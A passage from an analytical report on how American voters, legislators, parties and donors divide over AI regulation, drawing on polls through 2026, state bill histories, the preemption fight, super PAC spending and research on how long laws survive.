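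Democrats and Republicans differ more on whether the government has done enough to regulate AI. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), majorities of both parties said it had done too little, but the Democratic majority was 22 points larger. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) found a gap of almost the same size among likely voters in Georgia.

Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues (2025), political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, describe the parties as "of one mind" on strict regulation. Democrats in their poll were 12 points more likely than Republicans to support it, but party had no significant effect after they adjusted for ideology, age, education and other characteristics. Because most liberals are Democrats and most conservatives are Republicans, adjusting for ideology removes much of what separates the parties. A member of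 Congress who wants to know what Republican voters think needs the unadjusted figure.

*Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that general concern was equal between the parties in mid-2025. Polls disagree about the size of the partisan gap on the pace of AI development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a 22-point gap in a September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research center at the University of Chicago. YouGov (2026) found a gap of only 5 points about four months earlier.

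Republicans may have changed their minds between the two polls. By the second poll, leaders of major AI companies had called for a slowdown and President Trump had opposed one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. But the two pollsters used different samples and slightly different questions, so the change may be smaller than it looks.

International cooperation also divides the parties in some polls but not in others. In Fox's May poll, six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently. But the Program for Public Consultation, a University of Maryland group, found large majorities of both parties in favor of treaties to regulate large-scale AI programs. Republicans may have found cooperation easier to accept in the Maryland poll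 because its question described a specific purpose, whereas Fox's offered independence as the alternative.

In the AP-NORC poll, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call competition with countries such as China a high priority. But when Fox News asked voters in December 2025 to choose between careful development and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China, eight in ten chose careful development, including majorities of both parties. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) found a clear party difference on whether to accept stricter rules at the risk of losing the lead to China, though more Republicans favored regulation than opposed it.

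The widest gaps concern AI's economic and environmental costs. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports a 30-point gap on whether AI carries a high risk of increasing inequality. Opposition to data centers, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on, differed by 32 points in Georgia but 15 in the Annenberg survey. The Georgia poll asked about building more data centers, while the Annenberg survey asked about data centers in the respondent's own area. Some Republicans may accept data centers in principle but not near their homes.

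| Subject | Position | Democrats | Republicans | Gap (points) | Source and sponsor | Date and sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Federal regulation is important | 82% | 71% | 11 | Fox News | April 2023, 1,004 voters |
| Safeguards | Protect the public before promoting innovation | 83% | 77% | 6 | Fox News | May 2026, 1,002 voters |
| Safeguards | Create a federal AI agency | 85% | 79% | 6 | Program for Public Consultation, University of Maryland | Published July 2026, national |
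| Safeguards | Require a government test for programs that make critical decisions | 82% | 78% | 4 | Program for Public Consultation, University of Maryland | Published July 2026, national |
| Amount of regulation | Regulate AI strictly | 66% | 54% | 12 | Eichen and colleagues, UMass Amherst | April 2025, national |
| Amount of regulation | The government has done too little | 80% | 58% | 22 | Annenberg Public Policy Center | June–July 2026, 1,320 adults |
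| Amount of regulation | The government should do more, instead of companies regulating themselves | 82% | 61% | 21 | Atlanta Journal-Constitution | October 2026, 1,000 likely Georgia voters |
| Pace and danger | More concerned than excited | 51% | 50% | 1 | Anderson and Bishop, Pew | June 2025, 5,023 adults |
| Pace and danger | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% | 5 | YouGov, The Economist | May–June 2026, national |
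| Pace and danger | AI is developing too quickly | 76% | 54% | 22 | Labow, AP-NORC | September 2026, 2,140 adults |
| Pace and danger | High risk of human extinction | 40% | 24% | 16 | The Pulse of NH, ABC News and The Washington Post | October 2026, national |
| Other countries | Coordinate regulation with them | About 60% | About 40% | About 20 | Fox News | May 2026, 1,002 voters |
| Other countries | Trust the European Union to regulate AI effectively | 54% | About 33% | About 21 | Anderson and Bishop, Pew | March 2025, 3,605 adults |
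| Costs | High risk of greater economic inequality | 66% | 36% | 30 | The Pulse of NH, ABC News and The Washington Post | October 2026, national |
| Costs | Oppose new data centers in own area | 69% | 54% | 15 | Annenberg Public Policy Center | June–July 2026, 1,320 adults |
| Costs | Oppose building more data centers | 79% | 47% | 32 | Atlanta Journal-Constitution | October 2026, 1,000 likely Georgia voters |

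### How firm the answers are

General statements about safety are easy to agree with. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government, but they rated each priority separately and didn't have to give anything up. Fox's questions are more informative because voters had to choose between caution and speed, or between the public interest and innovation.

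People who want AI regulated also disagree about who should do it. In Fox's December poll, 28% of voters wanted the technology industry to oversee AI, 26% chose state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president.

Many people have opinions about AI without knowing much about it. In Annenberg's summer survey, 28% of Republicans and 19% of Democrats had heard little or nothing about AI. In the spring, a third of respondents weren't sure whether the federal government or the states should take the lead on regulation.

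Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in both seasons. Between the two interviews, their answers on local data centers correlated at 0.55, and their expectations of AI's effect on the country at 0.64. Both figures are lower than the 0.76 that Druckman and colleagues found for ratings of the other party over a longer interval. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that party leaders could change opinions about AI more easily than party loyalties.

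Some poll sponsors campaign on AI policy, including the AI Policy Institute, which promotes public oversight of AI. Its *New Polling* (2026) found that 81% of voters in competitive states and districts wanted guardrails. Tech.co's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (2026) reports the institute's figures by party, 82% for Democrats and 77% for Republicans. These are close to Fox's and the University of Maryland's results, so the sponsor's aims probably did not inflate them much.

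The sponsor may matter more on other questions. In a poll for Demand Progress, which campaigns against blocking state AI laws, only 18% of Republicans and 8% of Democrats trusted companies to give safety enough priority, according to Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks on AI* (2025). The Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found much less distrust, with 53% of Republicans and 65% of Democrats having little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Some of the difference probably comes from the wording, since someone can think a company is generally responsible and still want it to do more about safety.

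### Whether the parties are moving apart

Partisan change is clearest in views of AI companies. Axios (2026) and the Harris Poll publish an annual ranking of corporate reputations. In 2024, OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats. By 2026 the difference was 12 points, and the gaps for Nvidia, Meta and X had also widened.

The ranking covers only prominent companies, because Axios (2026) and Harris first ask a national sample which companies come to mind. Partisan differences did not grow for companies in general. The average partisan gap among the ten best-rated companies fell from 2.55 to 2.3 points in a year, according to The Harris Poll's *The 2026 Axios Harris Poll 100 Corporate Reputation Rankings* (2026).

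Polls that repeat the same question are the best test of whether this change extends to other opinions about AI. In the table below, a negative gap means Republicans were more likely to hold the position.

| Position | Years or seasons compared | Democrats | Republicans | Gap (points) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI | 2023, 2025 | 46%, 51% | 59%, 50% | −13, 1 | Anderson and Bishop |
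| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI | 2024, 2026 | 54%, 74% | 70%, 61% | −16, 13 | Pew Research Center |
| Little or no confidence in AI companies | 2024, 2026 | 59%, 65% | 60%, 53% | −1, 12 | Pew Research Center |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | Spring, summer 2026 | 77%, 80% | 53%, 58% | 24, 22 | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| Oppose new data centers in own area | Spring, summer 2026 | 57%, 69% | 39%, 54% | 18, 15 | Annenberg Public Policy Center |

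The Pew Research Center (2026) interviewed 5,119 adults for the later figures on confidence, and its result on companies supports the Harris finding. The parties' equal levels of concern in 2025 look less like a settled agreement because Democrats' concern had risen since 2021 while Republicans' had fallen since 2023, and the two trends were crossing at the time of the survey.

Confidence in the government to regulate AI seems to depend partly on who is president. In April 2023, under Joe Biden, 50% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans told Fox News they had at least some confidence in the government to regulate AI properly. In January 2026, under Donald Trump, 57% of supporters of his MAGA movement said the same (Fox News, 2026). Overall confidence had barely changed, falling from 39% to 36%.

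Opinions of companies may have changed for the same reason. Trump had embraced the AI industry, but his administration quarreled with Anthropic over the company's refusal to let its technology be used for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. The partisan gap in Anthropic's Harris rating was only 1 point. If Democrats had turned against AI companies in general, we would expect them to have rated Anthropic lower too.

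Results for one company are weak evidence, though, and some groups were more familiar with Anthropic than others. A Caltech survey found that men were about 12 points more likely than women to have heard of it, and that awareness of AI companies also differed by party. Anthropic's narrow partisan gap may partly reflect who knew enough to have an opinion.

Demand for regulation shows no similar split. In Annenberg's polls, the gap between Democrats and Republicans on whether the government had done too little barely changed between spring and summer. Each wave included about 650 Democrats and 510 Republicans, so each gap could be off by about 7 points. Opposition to local data centers rose sharply in both parties. But four months is too short to detect a slow split like the one over environmental spending.

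Views on whom to trust with AI have therefore begun to divide along party lines, but there is little evidence yet that the parties are moving further apart on whether to have rules. The divide over trust could still lead to one over rules. Republicans who trust the companies and the president may see less need for new laws. Some Democrats who say the government has done too little may also be criticizing Trump, so their answers could change under a Democratic president. A gap that survived a change of president would be much stronger evidence that the parties have divided over AI regulation.

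None of these polls asked how people feel about those who disagree with them on AI.

### Trust in neither party

When polls ask Americans which party they trust on AI, the most common answer is neither. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% thought the Democrats would handle it better, 21% the Republicans, and 39% trusted neither. An NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters, taken in February and March 2026, had a similar result (The Washington Times, 2026). Particle.news' *NBC Poll* gives the figures as 19% for the Democrats, 20% for the Republicans and 33% for neither, while 24% thought the parties were about the same.

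Voters look much more partisan when nearly all choose a party. In April 2026, Fox News (2026) asked which party would handle AI better, and 51% said the Democrats and 46% the Republicans. Among Republicans, 84% chose their own party, compared with only about half in the AP-NORC poll, where roughly three in ten supporters of each party said neither.

In the spring of 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris, the 2024 Democratic candidate, would have done better or worse than Trump in eight policy areas (*Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 2026). On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would have done better. That 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight; the gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy were 75 or 76 points. Naming two presidential candidates encourages people to answer as partisans, so the answers reflect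 views of Harris and Trump more than views of any AI policy.

Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at Annenberg, thinks either party could gain by convincing voters that it has the right approach. That gives party leaders a reason to take distinct positions, even though most voters in both parties want more regulation.

### Divisions among Republican voters

Republican voters disagree among themselves about preemption, a federal law or action that stops states from making or enforcing their own rules. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports a survey of almost 6,200 Americans conducted for the Institute for Family Studies, which had already warned publicly against preempting state AI laws.

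In an experiment within the survey, each respondent read about a Democratic or Republican candidate who took one of three positions: making AI companies liable for harm to children, limiting state regulation of AI, or speeding up permits for power plants that would supply data centers. Toscano and Stone randomly assigned the candidate's party and position, then asked respondents whether the position made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate.

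Liability for harm to children appealed to both Trump and Harris voters. Trump voters' views on preemption depended on where they lived. They reacted very negatively to Republican candidates who supported it in the 17 states where Trump had done best in 2024, but favored such candidates in the states where he had done worst, possibly because preemption would block laws written by Republicans in the first group of states and by Democrats in the second.

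Toscano and Stone grouped the states this way only after noticing that Republican voters in six states they had studied closely differed from those elsewhere, so the pattern needs to be tested on new data. They also caution that people are poor judges of how a single issue would change their vote. If the pattern holds, Republican supporters of preemption risk losing voters in the states that most reliably elect their party.

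Republican voters also hear conflicting messages from their own side. Toscano and Stone showed respondents statements by public figures without naming the speakers. Among all voters, 44% agreed with Republican senator Josh Hawley that AI works against working people, while 35% agreed with Trump's AI adviser David Sacks that the government should remove red tape to help American companies win. Voters might react differently if they knew who was speaking.

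### Other countries

For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, Britain, China, Germany, India, South Africa and the United States in December 2025. Respondents compared pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war. The proposals varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, relied on governments or companies, and worked nationally or internationally.

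Respondents were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first. The preference was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, and it was statistically significant in every country surveyed except China. Left–right ideology and trust in government had no clear relationship with support for regulating AI, but people who thought AI was risky were more supportive.

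These results suggest that support for AI regulation need not divide left from right, but they are weak evidence about American parties. Only 2,012 of the respondents were American, and the analysis was of ideology, which is not the same as party. It also combined all seven countries, so averaging could hide a divide in one of them.

A national average can also hide a divide between parties. Lundgren and Tallberg found that Americans had no clear preference between national and international regulation, while respondents in Britain and Germany preferred international regulation. Fox's voters were also split, 51% to 49%, but the two parties had opposite majorities.

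Democrats and Republicans also differ in how much they trust European regulators. In Pew's March 2025 survey, 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, while 36% trusted the United States. The figures for Republicans were almost exactly reversed. Presenting an AI rule as a European model could therefore increase Democratic support and reduce Republican support, even if voters in both parties liked what the rule required.

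## How legislators, parties and donors have lined up on AI

Many voters could change their minds about AI regulation if politicians gave them a reason. For several years after American legislatures first took up AI, neither party had a settled position, so lawmakers had little party guidance to follow or to pass on to voters.

### State legislators in the early years

Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, studied that period by surveying state legislators and examining the histories of AI bills in three states. They emailed 7,355 legislators in December 2021, and 129 offices in 44 states replied.

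| Position | Democrats | Republicans | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% | 6 |
| Support privacy legislation | 70% | 61% | 9 |
| Risks outweigh benefits: personalized recommendations | 53% | 48% | 5 |
| Risks outweigh benefits: self-driving vehicles | 28% | 31% | −3 |
| Risks outweigh benefits: automation of jobs | 30% | 18% | 12 |
| Risks outweigh benefits: police use | 51% | 18% | 33 |
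| Risks outweigh benefits: autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% | 36 |
| Prefer formal government regulation | 67% | 38% | 29 |

Legislators in both parties generally agreed that AI was risky and that regulating it now was better than waiting. They disagreed about police and military use of AI, and about how far government should go in regulating it. Most Republicans preferred less formal oversight, and support for building the government's own AI expertise was about 31 points lower among Republicans than among Democrats.

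About 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans took part, so a gap of less than roughly 17 points could easily be due to chance. The gaps on policing, weapons and formal regulation are wider than that, but the parties could still differ moderately where the table shows near-agreement. Only 2% of the legislators replied, and those already interested in AI may have been more likely to answer.

### What turns a bill partisan

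Jacobson and colleagues name four triggers that can make a new issue partisan:

- **Problem definition:** what lawmakers think has gone wrong, such as racial discrimination or a lack of transparency.
- **Policy tool:** what the bill would do about it, from a simple notice to a ban.
- **Stakeholders:** who lobbies and testifies, and which party trusts them.
- **Policy area:** whether lawmakers treat the bill as a matter of crime, employment, education or technology.

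A bill Idaho passed in 2019 shows how all four work. It was about the algorithms courts use to estimate the risk of releasing a defendant before trial.

Supporters first described the problem as racial bias. One legislator denied that the algorithms were biased, and a representative of criminal defense lawyers testified that the real unfairness was in the bail system, which the algorithms could help replace. The bill's Republican sponsor, Representative Chaney, then complained instead that nobody could see how much weight an algorithm gave each factor.

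The bill's remedy changed along with the problem it was meant to address. The original bill required proof that the algorithms were free of bias, which some people doubted anyone could provide. The final version only opened the records behind the algorithms to public inspection, with no exception for trade secrets.

The main stakeholder was the American Bail Coalition, a trade group for bail insurers, whose director helped draft the bill. Bail insurers lose business when courts release people without bail, so they had a reason to want the algorithms restricted. An established industry was therefore asking Republican legislators for regulation.

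Supporters also moved the bill into a different policy area. A witness from the American Civil Liberties Union described a lawsuit over Idaho's use of algorithms in Medicaid, the public health insurance program. The testimony interested some legislators who had opposed the bill, because the bill now looked like a check on government technology rather than a change to criminal justice. Jacobson and colleagues call this tactic "subsystem shopping," in which advocates of a new issue choose which existing policy area to attach it to.

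The bill barely cleared its first committee, but the full legislature passed it unanimously. Republicans dominated that legislature, so the vote is better evidence that Republicans can support AI regulation than that the parties can cooperate. To win the unanimous vote, the bill's supporters dropped the requirement most likely to change how courts treated defendants.

In Illinois, bipartisan agreement on regulating AI in hiring began to weaken when legislators added a reporting requirement. A 2019 law that required employers to notify applicants and get their consent before using AI to review video interviews passed with support from both parties. A 2021 amendment required some employers to report the race and ethnicity of the people they interviewed and hired. Although the amendment had no enforcement provisions, a small group of Republicans in each chamber voted against it.

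In Colorado, by contrast, a 2021 bill on discrimination in insurance pricing passed on a party-line vote. Insurance associations, chambers of commerce and insurance agents testified against it or asked for exemptions, and civil rights and consumer groups testified for it. No academics testified. A year later, Republicans split over a bill that stopped police and public schools from acquiring more facial recognition tools. Six academics supported it, and the only two witnesses against it came from a security trade association and Clearview AI, which sells the technology.

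The facial recognition bill was stricter than the insurance bill, which required only testing and reporting. A strict tool is therefore not enough to unite Republicans in opposition. The academics may have helped, as Jacobson and colleagues suggest. But the stricter bill also restricted government agencies rather than private businesses, which Republicans may have minded less. The Colorado bills differed in several ways, so we can't tell from them which trigger mattered most. The study also covers only bills that became law, and partisan conflict may have stopped others from passing.

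### Why cooperation was easy, and what narrowed it

According to Jacobson and colleagues, cooperation came easily because nobody had yet decided what kind of issue AI was. Neither party had claimed it as its own issue, both were willing to listen to academics on specific questions, and AI developers had not yet learned to lobby in state capitals. Some established industries wanted rules that would protect them from AI.

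Some of this agreement was shallow. A Republican could vote for a notice requirement because it was cheap and implicitly approved the use of AI in hiring, while a Democrat could vote for it as a first step toward tougher rules. Jacobson and colleagues think cooperation became harder once legislators proposed tougher rules, developers organized their lobbying, and AI became tied to issues the parties already disagreed on.

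Their data end in 2022, so their account of the later narrowing is less well supported than their account of the early agreement. They do point to some national changes. At an international summit in Paris in 2025, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. His administration also removed "safety" from the name of the federal AI Safety Institute.

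In 2023 the parties seemed to be converging on AI regulation. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 elected county, city and township officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Support for government regulation rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats, narrowing the gap from 32 points to 16. Officials in both parties expected AI to have similar effects, but Democrats still favored a wider range of specific policies, including rules to make AI systems safe and fair.

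These opinions were probably not very firm. About half the officials said they didn't know enough to make decisions about AI, and most thought they were unlikely to have to in the next few years. The second survey also ended months before President Biden issued his executive order on AI in October 2023, so Republican officials expressed their support for regulation before the best-known example of it came from a Democratic president.

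### Congress and the states

In May 2025 House Republicans passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked Congress to drop the moratorium. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, proposed removing it, and on July 1 the Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1.

That margin overstates how much senators agreed. Ted Cruz of Texas, the moratorium's main advocate in the Senate, voted to remove it once he had clearly lost. The vote shows how little support the moratorium had by then, but not how many senators wanted states to write their own AI laws.

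In November, Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025) reported that Republican leaders were trying again with new preemption language, but Congress didn't pass it. On December 11, President Trump issued an executive order. It directed a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, and it also cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Seven months later, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement that some state AI laws must give way where they conflict with federal regulation. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC, a privacy group, denies that the commission has this power.

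Some Republicans in the states still object to federal preemption of state AI laws. Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida, opposed it and called for state laws. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, plans to reintroduce a bill that would make AI companies publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who reveal problems. He accepts federal rules for catastrophic risks but wants states to keep control of issues such as fraud and children's safety, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

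Republican support for state AI safety laws seems to have varied between states. New York's RAISE Act, which places safety duties on developers of the most advanced models, passed the state Senate by 58 to 1 and the Assembly by 119 to 22 in June 2025. Even if every Democrat voted for it, at least 17 of the 22 Republican senators and 16 of the 47 Republican Assembly members must have done so too. California's SB 53, which has similar aims, won final approval in the state Senate that September by 29 to 8. Ten of the 40 senators were Republicans, and most of those ten probably voted no.

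In Congress, the main attempt at a compromise came from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered their first draft in June. A safety group criticized the draft for doing too little about the dangers of advanced AI. They introduced it in July as the FRONTIER Act. The bill applied only to developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and barred states from adding new duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports.

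That compromise came under strain within weeks of the November elections, when Trahan released an outline of a new version that would override weaker state laws but let stronger ones stand. Obernolte had not agreed to the change, and Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan might go ahead without him. She needed Republican support less once her party had won the House.

Democrats are also divided. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who caucuses with the party, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a bill to pause data center construction. But in May 2026, Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, signed a replacement for his state's AI law. EPIC said the new law removed important safety and testing requirements.

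### Money on both sides

Two rival networks of super PACs campaigned on AI in 2026. Super PACs are committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. One network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The other network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that the AI company Anthropic gave half of the $80 million raised by Public First Action, which is part of that network.

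Anthropic's donations are a poor guide to what it spent on candidates. Sledge (2026) notes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the company gave millions to a nonprofit associated with Public First on the condition that the money not go to elections. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately gave $1 million to the Public First network.

Public First says it spent more than $63 million on the elections, and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Each network has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans. Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* covers candidates Leading the Future backed early on, and its *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* covers later ones. White's *Crypto and AI’s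 $250 million election goes sideways* (2026) lists some of the Republicans Public First supported.

| Network | Democrats it backed | Republicans it backed | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Melissa Bean (Illinois), Jimmy Panetta (California), Ben McAdams (Utah) | Darline Graham (South Carolina), Aaron Flint (Montana), Jay Obernolte (California), Byron Donalds (Florida) | Fox News, Fox News, NDTV Profit |
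| Public First | Alex Bores (New York), Scott Wiener (California), Valerie Foushee (North Carolina) | Celeste Maloy (Utah), Pete Ricketts (Nebraska), Rhett Marques (Alabama) | NDTV Profit, White |

Their biggest fight was in the Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against Bores, who had co-written the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. The industry's spending may have helped defeat Bores, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

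The networks' choices suggest that politically active donors expect to find allies in both parties. But the largest donors on the industry's side lean Republican in their other giving. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Andreessen and Horowitz contributed $116 million over the election cycle, mainly to Republicans, and that Brockman and his wife gave $50 million, also mostly to Republican campaigns. In October, Leading the Future lost its only named Democratic donor, the investor Ron Conway.

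The energy companies' move toward the Republicans is an imperfect precedent, because AI companies themselves disagree about regulation and have financed both sides.

A third group, Guardrails Alliance, presents itself as a coalition of workers and activists who want stronger rules. It spent more than $1 million each to oppose Flint and Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from California, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

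### The elections of November 2026

The elections of November 3 left Democrats with at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats in the next Congress. They also gained six governorships, for a total of 30. Many had campaigned against data centers or the technology industry.

In South Carolina, which Trump won by 18 points in 2024, the Democrat Annie Andrews defeated Graham after calling her "Data Center Darline". Super PACs linked to Leading the Future had spent between $4.1 million and $4.8 million on Graham, according to different counts.

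Republicans were losing almost everywhere, so that result isn't clear evidence that voters rejected the AI industry. Marques lost in Alabama although Public First, which wants more regulation, had spent $960,000 on him in the primary. Susan Collins in Maine and Mike Rogers in Michigan lost with support from Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group. If AI had decided these races, candidates backed by supporters of regulation should have done noticeably better than others in their party, but there are too few close races to tell whether they did.

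The networks' records of wins don't help much either, because Leading the Future mostly chose safe seats in the general election. Its candidates won 41 of 48 congressional races, with two still undecided, compared with ten of 17 for Public First. By late October, only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, according to Sledge.

In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. But the question did not separate AI from data centers, and people are poor judges of what decides their vote, as Toscano and Stone warned about their own survey.

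Local ballot measures are better evidence, because voters could decide on data centers without choosing a party. Stan reports that voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 measures. But places that hold such a vote probably have more opposition than most, and someone who doesn't want a data center nearby may have no opinion on testing advanced models.

Politicians will act on what they think won or lost the election, even if they are wrong. Greg Casar, who leads the progressive Democrats in the House, said his party must prioritize protecting Americans from "AI billionaires". Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist, told Miller and colleagues that her party's message about beating China had failed where it most needed to work. If other Republicans agree with her, the election could make them more willing to regulate AI.

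After Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida, he came out in favor of state AI regulation. In Kansas, however, an Alliance for a Better Future advertisement supporting a Republican senator, who lost his seat, praised AI and warned that Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders would regulate it for their own benefit. It gave Republican voters a reason to oppose regulation based on who supported it, and the model of Nettasinghe and colleagues predicts that an issue can split along party lines in this way.

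### A party issue or a split within each party

This record partly fits the view that AI is becoming a party issue, with Democrats for regulation and Republicans against it. It also partly fits the view that AI divides each party between the industry's allies and its critics.

The first reading is stronger on federal preemption and relations with the industry. A Republican president has led the effort to override state laws, the biggest pro-industry donors mostly favor Republicans, and Democrats have just won an election in which many of them campaigned against technology companies. Trahan's break with Obernolte also fits this reading.

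Positions on safety rules themselves often cross party lines. Most Republican senators in New York voted for the RAISE Act, and Republicans in Utah and Florida want state rules that the White House and much of the industry oppose. Since the election, more than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, and Maloy has released a joint proposal with two Democrats. Panetta has emphasized innovation and competitiveness in language similar to Leading the Future's.

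On balance, AI safety rules still divide each party, but the fight over who may write them has begun to follow party lines. Support for the rules themselves could also split by party if Republicans came to see every state safety law as a challenge to their president.

Several coming decisions would help tell the readings apart:

| Decision | AI is becoming a party issue if | AI divides each party if |
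|---|---|---|
| House vote on Trahan's bill | Nearly all Democrats vote yes and nearly all Republicans no | Many members of each party cross over |
| State safety bills in Utah and Florida | Republican legislators reject them as an obstacle to Trump's policy | Republican legislators pass them |
| Party platforms in 2028 | One endorses federal preemption and the other mandatory safety rules | Both promise safeguards, or neither takes a clear position |
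| Primaries in 2028 | Candidates in each party compete to be toughest on the other party's AI policy | Allies and critics of the industry run against each other in both parties |

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats need at least four Republicans to pass an AI law and at least 11 to override a veto by Trump. Crowell & Moring reports that 73 senators voted on November 9 to advance a bill on federal permits that would also protect electricity customers from the costs of data centers. The vote is evidence of cooperation on energy and construction, but it did not require senators to decide how to regulate advanced AI.

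Party-line votes in Congress can be a poor guide to where each party stands on AI, because members of a minority party often vote against the majority's bills for reasons unrelated to their content, and a large bill covers many subjects. A separate vote on a single amendment, such as one on whether to keep stronger state safety laws, would be better evidence.

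## Which rules survive a change of power

A government that dislikes a safety rule often doesn't need to repeal it. Patashnik and Zelizer, in *The Struggle to Remake Politics* (2013), point out that opponents can also starve a program of money, or pass a later policy that leaves the old one without effect. An AI safety rule in the United States can end or weaken in at least six ways:

| Method | What happens | Who can do it |
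|---|---|---|
| Repeal | The rule leaves the books | Whoever made it, or a higher authority |
| Amendment | The text becomes weaker or stricter | Whoever made it, or a higher authority |
| Loss of funds | The rule remains, but nobody is paid to apply it | The legislature, through its budget |
| Non-enforcement | Officials stop inspecting or penalizing | The heads of agencies, and prosecutors |
| Delay | The date when duties begin moves back | Usually whoever made the rule |
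| Preemption | Federal law blocks a state's rule | Congress, or courts applying federal law |

Loss of funds, non-enforcement and preemption all leave the rule's text untouched, so a count of repealed laws would miss them.

### How long federal laws and programs last

To study how long laws and programs last, political scientists use survival analysis, a method that medical researchers use to study how long patients live. They estimate the hazard, which is the chance that a law ends in a given year if it has lasted until then. If h₁ is the hazard in the first year, h₂ in the second and so on, the share of laws still in force after n years is

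S(n) = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₙ)

A law that is still in force when the study ends counts as having lasted at least that long.

*After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010) followed federal domestic programs established between 1971 and 2003. Patashnik, a political scientist, summarized its estimates in an interview with the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank. In each of its first ten years, a program had a 4% to 5% chance of being restructured or ended, including a 1% chance of being ended. At those rates, 34% to 40% of programs are restructured or ended within a decade, and about 10% are ended. About 15% had ended after 20 years, so the risk of ending was somewhat lower in the second decade.

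Berry and colleagues argue that a Congress is most likely to cut, transform or end a program when its partisan makeup differs substantially from that of the Congress that created it. This supports the last step in the argument about polarization, that rules are undone when the other party governs. But their data cover government programs, many of which exist to spend money. Requiring AI developers to test their models costs the government little, so a Congress looking for savings would have less reason to end the requirement.

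Ragusa and Birkhead (2015), in *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization*, studied only major repeals. They searched newspapers and reference books and found 89 between 1877 and 2012, an average of 1.3 per two-year Congress. Congress was especially likely to repeal tax laws, and it often repealed wartime laws soon after the war. Repeal became more likely as the coalition that had passed a law lost office, and less likely when the House and Senate were far apart ideologically.

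The largest effects came from the state of the majority party. As Ragusa and Birkhead (2015), in *Understanding when and why Congress repeals laws*, explain, repeal was most likely when the majority was ideologically united and had just returned from a long time in the minority. Each condition also strengthened the other. In simplified form, their model is

log(risk of repeal) = a + b × U + c × M + d × (U × M) + other factors

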